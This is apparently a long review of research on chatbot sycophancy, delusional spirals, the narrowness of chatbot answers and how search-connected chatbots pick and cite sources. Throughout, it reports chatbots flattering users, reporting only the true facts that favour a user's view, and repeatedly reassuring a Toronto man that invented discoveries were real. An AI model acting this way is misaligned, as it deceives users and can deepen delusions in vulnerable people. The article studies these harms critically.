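Suppose a user is 60% sure that coffee is harming her heart. Expressed as odds, that is 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, is

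new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the belief is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

She thinks the chatbot would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong. Each agreeing reply therefore triples her odds of being right. Her confidence rises to 82% after one reply, 93% after two, 98% after three and 99% after four.

But if the chatbot agrees with its users 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, the ratio of the two chances is 1. Its four replies are then no evidence about coffee, and she should still be only 60% sure.

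Repetition can mislead a user even if the chatbot isn't sycophantic. One honest reply might be evidence that favors a claim 3 to 1, but three more replies from the same model aren't three independent opinions, because they draw on the same training. Real users probably discount some of this repetition, since the experiments on attitudes and certainty mostly found small changes.

### How true statements can mislead

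Now suppose everything the chatbot says is true. Ten facts bear on whether coffee is harming her, and each shifts the odds by a factor of two. Four suggest that it is, and six suggest that it isn't.

| What she hears | Her odds | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 1.5 × 2⁴ ÷ 2⁶ = 0.375 | 27% |
| Only the four facts on her side | 1.5 × 2⁴ = 24 | 96% |

Every sentence in the four-fact answer would pass a fact-check. The main limit of grounding is that it can make each statement accurate without ensuring that the chatbot mentions the facts on the other side.

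In practice, she doesn't know that there are ten facts or that the chatbot will mention every one in her favour. If she knew both, she could work out that the six it left out were against her.

Selectively presented facts can also do a lot of harm outside chatbots. CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota, describes a study of Facebook links about COVID vaccines. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but far more people saw unflagged stories that made vaccines look harmful, such as a report of a rare death after vaccination. Unflagged stories lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 for flagged ones.

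### The rule-discovery experiment

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* applies the same reasoning to a user who tells a chatbot her guess about how something works and gets an example in reply. An impartial chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, so over time her belief settles on the hypothesis that fits the world best. But a sycophantic chatbot gives examples that would be typical if her guess were right, and she treats them as independent evidence.

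Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis does not change. If 30% of users begin with the right guess, about 30% will end with it. But each user grows more certain of her own guess. These users have no confirmation bias and are mistaken only about where the examples come from.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people. They gave participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the underlying rule, which was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

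| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The sequences chosen to fit a guess also had to obey the real rule, so true examples misled these participants. A participant who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which obeys the real rule but doesn't help reveal it. The chatbot with no instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses.

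Random sequences worked better than sequences chosen to contradict the participant's guess. One possible reason is that a contradicting sequence can still depend on the guess. Batista and Griffiths give the example 2-8-14, which rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "even numbers in rising order". Random sequences did not depend on the guess and could contradict parts of it that nobody had thought to question.

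The large fall in confidence in the random group was mostly justified, because about 70% of its members still had the wrong rule. More people dropped out of that group than out of the others. If they were the most confused, its success rate is somewhat too high, but that could hardly explain a fivefold difference from the ordinary chatbot. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths also note that the task was abstract and had low stakes, and people may respond differently when they discuss beliefs they care about.

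### A model of delusional spiralling

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations, in which the user's opinion can change from one turn to the next. Each conversation is about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out 50% sure, and each round has four steps.

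1. The user states an opinion. The surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if neither fact does.
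4. The user revises her belief by Bayes's rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, meaning the share of replies that were sycophantic. They called a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. With one that was always sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations, because the replies carried no information and the user became convinced of whichever view she had stated first. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate detectably. A chatbot that made up facts at random caused fewer spirals than one that made them up to please the user.

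They then restricted the chatbot to true facts but let it choose which one to report. They compare this to a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation and cites its sources, but is still rewarded in training for pleasing users. Spirals became less common, but at 10% sycophancy the rate was still higher than the impartial chatbot's.

In the model, when the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful but always sycophantic chatbot does so whenever at least one of its two facts supports that view, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). This does little harm at first, because she states the true view just as often and then mostly hears facts that support it. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the false view, she states it so often that most of the facts she hears support it. Three misleading facts at the start are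 enough to take her past that point.

Retrieving more documents would not necessarily help, because a system that reports only what suits the user would have more to select from. If the chatbot had ten facts to choose from instead of two, at least one would favour the false view 99% of the time.

The simulations show that a spiral can happen without careless thinking, but they can't show how often it does. The rates depend on numbers that Chandra and colleagues chose, and the simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) accepts that reinforced beliefs are a concern, but argues that sustained affirmation may also change a person's sense of reality. The simulations don't cover that possibility because they model only a single yes-or-no belief.

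The model may underestimate drift because it keeps the level of sycophancy fixed. Real chatbots tend to agree more when users sound more certain, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found. A user who grows more confident may therefore get more agreement.

### Warning users

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. This user was much less likely to spiral, but the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels the risk fell, because constant agreement is easy to spot.

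The risk also remained when a warned user talked to a truthful chatbot. The truthful sycophantic chatbot misled warned users more than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting among true facts leaves fewer signs for a suspicious user to notice.

An experiment with real people had a less encouraging result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For some of these people, the banner added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both versions of the warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective. Neither significantly changed how strongly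 people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect.

The title overstates the contrast between perception and influence. The warnings lowered people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance, and lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant. A small benefit is therefore still possible. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much influence the warnings could have removed.

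### Records of real conversations

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints a New York Times analysis of his full transcript. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi, and over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to it. He came to believe they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

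Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant, but his own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users, many of them from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as showing signs of sycophancy, defined broadly enough to include simply summarising what the user had said. A more informative figure is that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed great significance to the user or their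 ideas.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues used the same people's logs to estimate how much earlier messages raised the odds that the next one would endorse a delusion. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them was weaker and lasted longer. The largest cumulative effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, with its earlier messages roughly tripling the odds on average. The other effects, including that of users' earlier messages on their own later ones, each multiplied the odds by about 1.3 to 1.5.

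Agreement with the user seems to be only part of the problem. The model's input includes its own earlier replies, so once it has endorsed a false idea, it tends to keep endorsing it. But Mehta and colleagues could show only that some messages tended to follow others. Something they did not measure, such as a user's worsening health, could have affected both sides of the conversation. An experiment could settle whether earlier messages caused later ones, but deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical.

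Most of the chats in these logs were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in 20-turn conversations with a language model playing troubled or conspiracy-minded users. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions, but GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back.

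Nobody can tell from these records how common such episodes are. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, left out logs without signs of delusion, and say such experiences may be rare. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) quotes an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. The reporters could not verify that figure, and it doesn't separate out people whose symptoms have nothing to do with a chatbot.

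### What broke the loop

Brooks began to doubt his discoveries when the experts and officials he had contacted did not reply. ChatGPT had told him that they were silent because his findings were so serious, which made evidence against his belief seem to support it. He finally described the work to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

Starting a new chat probably mattered more than changing models. When the New York Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation and asked for the next reply, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding about the influence of a chatbot's own earlier messages. But a new chat may not be a fresh start if the chatbot's memory carries over notes from the old one.

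Other episodes ended when a prediction failed or the user read about a similar case. CBS News reports that ChatGPT told a user named Small that she would meet her life partner at a bookstore, and her spiral ended when nobody came. According to Michigan Public, a man in New York State who was trying to "free" ChatGPT from OpenAI recognised his own situation when he read about Brooks. Talking to friends did not always help, as Brooks's best friend came to believe in the discoveries too after hearing about them from Brooks.

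*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes a user who passed outside criticism back to the chatbot. The user was Cheng, one of the researchers, who wrote a long set of instructions for a language model, including a detailed psychological self-portrait. By this account, Cheng was handing decisions over to the model within two days. Cheng asked a friend for criticism because it would not come from an AI, but then had the model write the reply and sent it without telling the friend. The friend noticed something robotic about the reply.

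Cheng recovered after another person interrupted the sessions and after a night's sleep on quetiapine, a psychiatric drug, though Cheng sometimes returned to the system. A later version of the system required Cheng to delete the conversation before switching between personal and analytical topics, and the problem did not recur. Cheng has been diagnosed with bipolar I disorder and had stayed up all night to finish the first version. Cheng and Song acknowledge they can't rule out a hypomanic episode, which sleep and quetiapine might also have relieved.

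## How wide a range of claims chatbots offer, and what retrieval adds

A chatbot that never flatters anyone could still narrow a population's views, by giving millions of people the same few claims.

### Counting distinct claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted the distinct claims in models' answers, and extended the count in 2026. It now covers 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, and 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, marriage, the Falklands War and K-pop. For each topic, they gave every model the same 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, both with and without retrieval. They analysed the resulting 1.7 million responses in three steps.

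1. A language model split each response into separate claims about the topic, about 70 million in all.
2. A second program grouped claims with the same meaning. Two claims have the same meaning if each implies the other.
3. Wright and colleagues worked out what share of the claims on a topic fell into each group, and turned the shares into a single score.

The second step is stricter than looking for similar sentences, since similar sentences can contradict each other. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added score 0.94 on a common similarity scale, where 1 means identical.

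The score is Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a sample:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of each group of claims. Suppose a chatbot's answers about coffee contain four distinct claims. The claim that coffee keeps people awake makes up 70% of the answers, and the other three make up 10% each. The first contributes 0.25 to the sum (−0.7 × ln 0.7) and the others 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94. The score is exp(0.94), or 2.6, so the four claims count as 2.6 equally common ones. If each had a share of 25%, the score would be 4.

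Larger samples turn up more rare claims, so Wright and colleagues trimmed the models' samples until all were about equally complete. In a check of how claims were grouped, about 14% of the leftover claims belonged in an existing group. These errors inflate the scores, so comparisons between systems are more reliable than the scores themselves.

### Newer models, search and retrieval

Newer models generally offered a more diverse range of claims in three of the four families tested, all but Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5's diversity score was more than five times as high as GPT-4o's.

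For comparison, Wright and colleagues searched Google for each topic's name and took the first 40 results. The search results had an average score of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 of GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples were less complete than the models' samples. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but on these scores it is about 16% less varied.

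Most models were much further behind. The table shows the scores implied by Wright and colleagues' statistical estimates.

| Source of the claims | Estimated diversity |
|---|---|
| Average model without retrieval | 940 |
| Average model with retrieval | 1,596 |
| First 40 Google results | 3,110 |
| Small models without retrieval | 1,130 |
| Medium models without retrieval | 910 |
| Large models without retrieval | 724 |

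Retrieval raised the average model's score by about 657, or 70%, but the result was still only about half the score for search. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, which gave the models short extracts from the first 20 results but based the search score on all 40 pages.

Wright and colleagues suspect that large models are less diverse because they memorise more of their training text and repeat it. Small models may also seem more diverse because they make more mistakes. The study did not check whether claims were true, so every invented claim counted as a new one. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5 had the highest diversity score, and although OpenAI doesn't disclose its size, it is almost certainly larger than the other companies' models in the study.

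### Where retrieval helps most

Retrieval helped more on topics connected with the United States, India, Russia, France and China, and on general topics such as democracy, than on topics connected with the other countries. It added more where the search results were more varied (r = 0.73). With only 12 countries and one group of general topics, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, but a positive correlation makes sense, because a model can't take claims from pages that don't contain them. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, which may have produced thinner material on some countries.

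They also compared the claims the models made without retrieval to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of the eight countries they could test, the models' claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was not true for any of the eight. Some of this is to be expected, because all the prompts were in English. But it still means someone who asks in English about another country's history will mostly get the version already available in English.

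### What one user sees

A typical chatbot user asks about a topic once or twice, so she never sees the variety found across 200 prompts, and a typical searcher doesn't read 40 web pages. The scores describe what a population could encounter if its members asked many different questions or opened many different results. If nearly everyone clicked on the first result, a search engine would spread far fewer claims than its score suggests.

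A high score also doesn't mean that an answer covers both sides of a dispute. Most of the distinct claims about K-pop are presumably details about bands and dates, and a model's answers could include thousands more of these without adding a single opinion. False claims raise the score as much as true ones, whether they come from a model or a web page.

Wright and colleagues built a simple retrieval system for the experiment and shuffled the order of the more relevant passages to see how varying the material affected the answers. A commercial system that always picks the same top passages might add less variety, while one that runs several searches might add more. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so it is unclear whether later models match search in the range of claims they offer.

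Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring what separate users get when they ask the same thing. They asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs, but the models gave only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Asking for alternatives produced more variety, but still far from the full range.

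Euclid's proof is correct and probably the best one to learn first. A group of human teachers might choose it nearly as often as chatbots do. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often useful, but they worry about people who want to explore a subject, and about the effect of millions of users getting the same example.

### Similar answers from different models

Asking several chatbots the same question may add little variety, because their answers are often similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between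 different models was nearly as high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar such answers would be anyway. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common (a similarity score of about 0.11). They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

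Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models favour certain ideas. Of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, as did 90.2% in the original researchers' data. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

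They also tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Developers could add such instructions without users having to do anything.

The rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues found doesn't refute *Artificial Hivemind*, which tested models at only one point in time. The two studies also measured different things. When Wright and colleagues applied the similarity method to the responses in their own study, most of the upward trend disappeared, and so did the benefit of retrieval. Two essays on democracy can contain different facts and still be very similar overall. The newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested were also about as repetitive as the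 older ones by the original measure, with an average similarity of 0.805 between a model's answers to the same request. Newer models may therefore be drawing on more facts without becoming more original in short creative tasks.

### A shared reluctance to recommend change

Different models can also give advice that is biased in the same direction, much as several of them pull partisans towards the centre. Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada tested models for status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their 24 policy scenarios, in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100% and presented each plan either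 as a new proposal or as an existing policy.

Across 28,800 responses, six chatbots supported a plan about 70% of the time if it already existed and about 34% of the time if it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation in responses came from differences between the chatbots, so asking a second one would seldom have given a different view.

Simple agreement with the user probably doesn't explain this. In the turbine example, the same chatbot advises against the change whether the staffer asks about introducing the pause or repealing it. Some caution about change is sensible, because reversing a policy has downsides and someone presumably had reasons for adopting it. But this caution probably doesn't justify doubling the rate of support when the trade-off is the same.

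The bias depended on the subject. ScholarPeer reports no clear sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. On cars, the chatbots took local habits into account and recommended electric vehicles more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada. But in both countries they recommended electric vehicles less often than people were already buying them, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). Advice like this could make people within a country more alike while preserving differences between countries. Wynes suggests asking the chatbot to argue for doing something new.

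### Knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, warns that relying on narrow answers for many years could lead to "knowledge collapse." Peterson argues that language models tend to reproduce the most common ideas in their training text and leave out rare ones. Because their answers are quick and easy to get, people use them instead of sources that contain the rare ideas. Those ideas then appear less often in what people write and learn, and the next generation may conclude that they aren't worth looking for.

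Peterson simulated this with a bell-shaped range of knowledge, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Each person either pays full price to learn something from the whole range or pays less for an AI answer from near the middle. Peterson estimated public knowledge from the 100 most recent things people had learned, then measured its distance from the full range, where 0 is a perfect match. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 with no discount on AI answers, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount.

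Collapse is not inevitable in this model, because people who realise that rare knowledge is valuable can pay to look for it. The numbers depend on what Peterson assumed about prices and how narrow AI answers are.

Wright and colleagues present their rising scores as evidence against this argument. The scores do weaken one of its assumptions, since newer models seem to leave out less. But the mechanism can work even if AI is becoming broader, as long as it is still narrower and easier to use than the alternative. Every model in their study was narrower than a basic web search. Their study also can't show whether people stop looking elsewhere. In the browsing data that Gholami and colleagues collected, people visited more websites after they began using chatbots, which is some evidence that they don't.

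Even a chatbot that offers a wide range of claims could reduce what a society knows if people stopped learning for themselves. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a model of this by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. People who study a subject to solve their own problem usually add something to general knowledge along the way. If an AI system solves the problem for them, they have less reason to study, and general knowledge could gradually disappear. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, argues that the outcome depends on how much less effort people would put into learning, which nobody has measured. It also argues that the model's assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is increasingly hard to defend.

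Using a variety of models might slow a related problem, in which models get worse by learning from text that other models wrote. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeatedly trained small language models on their own output. They divided the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, then pooled what the models wrote and used it for the next round of training. A single model did best at first, but over ten rounds a group of four was best at predicting real Wikipedia text. The models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and the experiment measured how well they predicted text, not how wide a range of claims they offered. Still, it suggests that relying on one dominant model does harm that takes time to appear.

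Retrieval could protect against collapse by supplying material the model did not produce, but only while such material exists. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of retrieval could vanish if AI-generated text fills the web, and they recommend limiting how much of that text retrieval collections contain. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates models that retrieve their own writing, describes a case such a limit would miss. A journalist writing about the best film of all time might ask ChatGPT for a list of candidates and then write every word of the article herself. Software that detects AI-generated text would not flag the article, and if ChatGPT retrieved it, it would be getting its own list back.

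## Which sources a search-connected chatbot finds and cites

Retrieval can bring in material that neither the user nor the model supplied, as long as the system finds it, reads it and uses it. If someone asks, "Coffee is bad for my heart, isn't it?", a chatbot connected to web search could miss or drop evidence to the contrary at five points.

1. Search terms. The model may search for "coffee heart damage" when "coffee heart health" would have brought up both kinds of study.
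2. Results. The search engine returns pages that match those words, so most of them are about harm.
3. Pages opened. The model sees a title and a line or two of each result, and may open only the alarming ones.
4. Claims accepted. It may open a study that found no harm and still side with the other pages.
5. Summary. The answer may list that study among its sources but leave out what it found.

The remedy depends on where the evidence disappears. Better search terms won't help if the model opens the reassuring study and then ignores it.

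### A wrong guess planted before the search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded what ten models did at each of the first four points. A program generated collections of 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and events, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. One question asked who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents from the time named the right author, and three later ones named someone else. The model could search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or open a document in full. It could do these up to eight times in total before it had to answer.

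In some trials the user only asked the question. In others the user also guessed the wrong author, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Xiao and Yu tested each model both ways on about 200 collections. The table gives, in percentage points, the accuracy each model lost because of the wrong guess and how much its accuracy then changed when they added one of two instructions.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Where it failed | Told to seek opposing evidence | Told to read both sides |
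|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Searching | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Searching | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | Opening | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | After opening | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | After opening | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | After opening | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | | −1.0 | −2.0 |
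| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | | Not tested | Not tested |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses for a reliable comparison.

Luna included the guessed name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user made no guess. As a result, its searches found a document naming the right author in only 20.5% of trials, down from 76%. When Luna opened such a document, it rarely accepted the user's guess, and Sol never did. Both models could evaluate the opposing evidence but mostly didn't find it.

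Qwen's searches still found opposing evidence in 66% of trials, but it opened that evidence only 39% of the time, down from 77%. MiniMax usually opened the evidence but still gave the wrong author's name in 45% of those trials, about twice as often as when the user made no guess.

General ability doesn't explain these differences, since Sol is the more capable of the two OpenAI models. The search tool may explain some of them. It matched exact words, so a search containing a name returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether a model biased its search or simply repeated the user's words, and results might depend less on the user's wording with a search engine that matches meaning. The models also had no prior knowledge to compare the documents with, whereas they know a good deal about coffee.

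Following a user's guess can also be reasonable. When the guess was right, Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points. On these figures, users' guesses would raise Luna's accuracy overall if they were right more than about 59% of the time.

### Telling a model to look for opposing evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on five of the six models that the wrong guess had harmed. The first was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen. All five models did better with the first than with the second, although MiniMax did worse with either instruction than with none. The second probably helped less because it covers only candidates the model has already seen. If every search result names the same author, for example, the model has no other candidate to check.

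The results don't support simply making models read more. When told to seek opposing evidence, MiniMax opened it more often but became less accurate. Given the same instruction, GLM opened it about as often as before, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used what it read. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory. The instruction helped some models and harmed others, as did Bhalla and Gligorić's instruction not to be sycophantic, so a developer would have to test it on each model.

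### The order of results and earlier searches

In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The model could take only three actions. Putting the wrong document first instead of the right one made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When Xiao and Yu pasted all the evidence into the prompt, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

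Reading further down the search results helped some models but not others. Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the right document, but in 43% of the other trials. MiniMax gave the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document. The comparison with pasted evidence isn't entirely fair, because there the models saw five full documents, three of which supported the right answer. Still, a search engine's ranking can evidently influence a chatbot's conclusion.

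Earlier searches can also affect later ones. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten search steps that led to a dead end. Qwen then changed its approach in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Seven other models also changed approach less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. A chatbot may therefore keep searching in the same direction for someone who has spent an hour asking about coffee's dangers, although these experiments used factual puzzles rather than questions of opinion.

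### Few links per answer, many websites overall

Outsiders usually can't see which pages a commercial chatbot found and rejected, so auditors count the pages it cites. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode) and to ordinary Google and Bing search. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025.

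On average, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 websites, while a page of ordinary search results listed 10.3 pages from 7.3. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited nothing in 38%. Yet across all the queries, 37% of the websites appeared only in AI answers, 38% appeared in both AI answers and search results, and about a quarter appeared only in Google or Bing results.

An AI search engine can show each user fewer websites than an ordinary search engine does, yet show its users as a group more of them. Suppose a thousand people each ask about a different food. The ordinary search engine gives each person ten links, but seven always go to the same seven health websites, so together they see at most 3,007 websites (7 + 3 × 1,000). The AI search engine gives each person only four links but never repeats a website, so together they see 4,000.

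Some of the breadth that Zhang and colleagues found comes from comparing six AI engines with two ordinary search engines. Copilot accounted for nearly half of the AI engines' citations. Each AI engine spread its citations more evenly across websites than Google or Bing, but the difference was statistically clear only for Gemini and Grok, and for ChatGPT when compared with Google but not Bing. Different websites can repeat the same claim, so the result doesn't contradict Wright and colleagues' finding that models with retrieval offered a narrower range of claims than a web search.

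*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of sources AI answers favour, using 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google in or before 2018. It mainly compared search-enabled GPT-4o mini, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google results.

| | GPT-4o mini with search | AI Overviews | Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per answer or results page | 3 (median) | 7 (mean) | 9 to 10 |
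| Share from encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | About 10% | About 10% |
| Share from news sites | 7.2% | About 2% | About 2% |
| Share from social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

About 40 of GPT-4o mini's 100 most cited websites were also in Google's top 100, an overlap of 25% when shared websites are divided by all the websites on either list. AI Overviews and Google's own results had about 80 of their top 100 in common. Results from Perplexity's search, with a Grok model writing the answers, supported the same general conclusions.

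GPT-4o mini's preference for reference works is compatible with the wide range of websites that Zhang and colleagues found, because an engine can cite Wikipedia often and still cite thousands of little-known sites once each. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Wikipedia made up nearly a third of the citations whose credibility they could rate.

Leaving out forums removes rumours and bad advice, but also first-hand accounts that no encyclopedia contains. Those accounts might help someone deciding whether to have knee surgery, though not someone looking up the capital of Peru. Huang and colleagues use the term "answer bubble" to describe how each system gives its users a different set of sources. If all of a system's users get much the same set, the result is closer to homogenisation than to Pariser's filter bubble, which depends on personalisation.

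### The political lean of cited sources

Zhang and colleagues also looked up the websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets from −10 (left) to +10 (right). All eight engines, including Google and Bing, had an average rating below zero. Gemini cited far-left or extreme-left sites in 6.4% of rated citations. Neutrality was measured as the share of answers citing sites whose ratings averaged exactly zero, and Grok had the lowest share, at 16%.

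That test is poor because an answer that cites one far-left site and one far-right site passes, while an answer whose sources average 0.1 fails. The queries were also a strange sample for judging politics. Zhang and colleagues chose only about 4% of them for being controversial, and well over a third were about entertainment or sport.

The researchers kept personalisation to a minimum, using private browsing where they could and turning off ChatGPT's memory, so their figures can't show whether liberals and conservatives get different sources. This is the bigger gap in the evidence on whether chatbots narrow an individual's perspective. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots recommended different authors to different personas, but none of the audits here tests whether the links in an ordinary answer also differ by persona.

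### Which source wins when documents disagree

Once a model has conflicting documents in its input, it has to choose between them or report the conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables about a fictional person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. The model first chose between them with no source named. Then Schuster and colleagues attributed each table to an invented source and calculated

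source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

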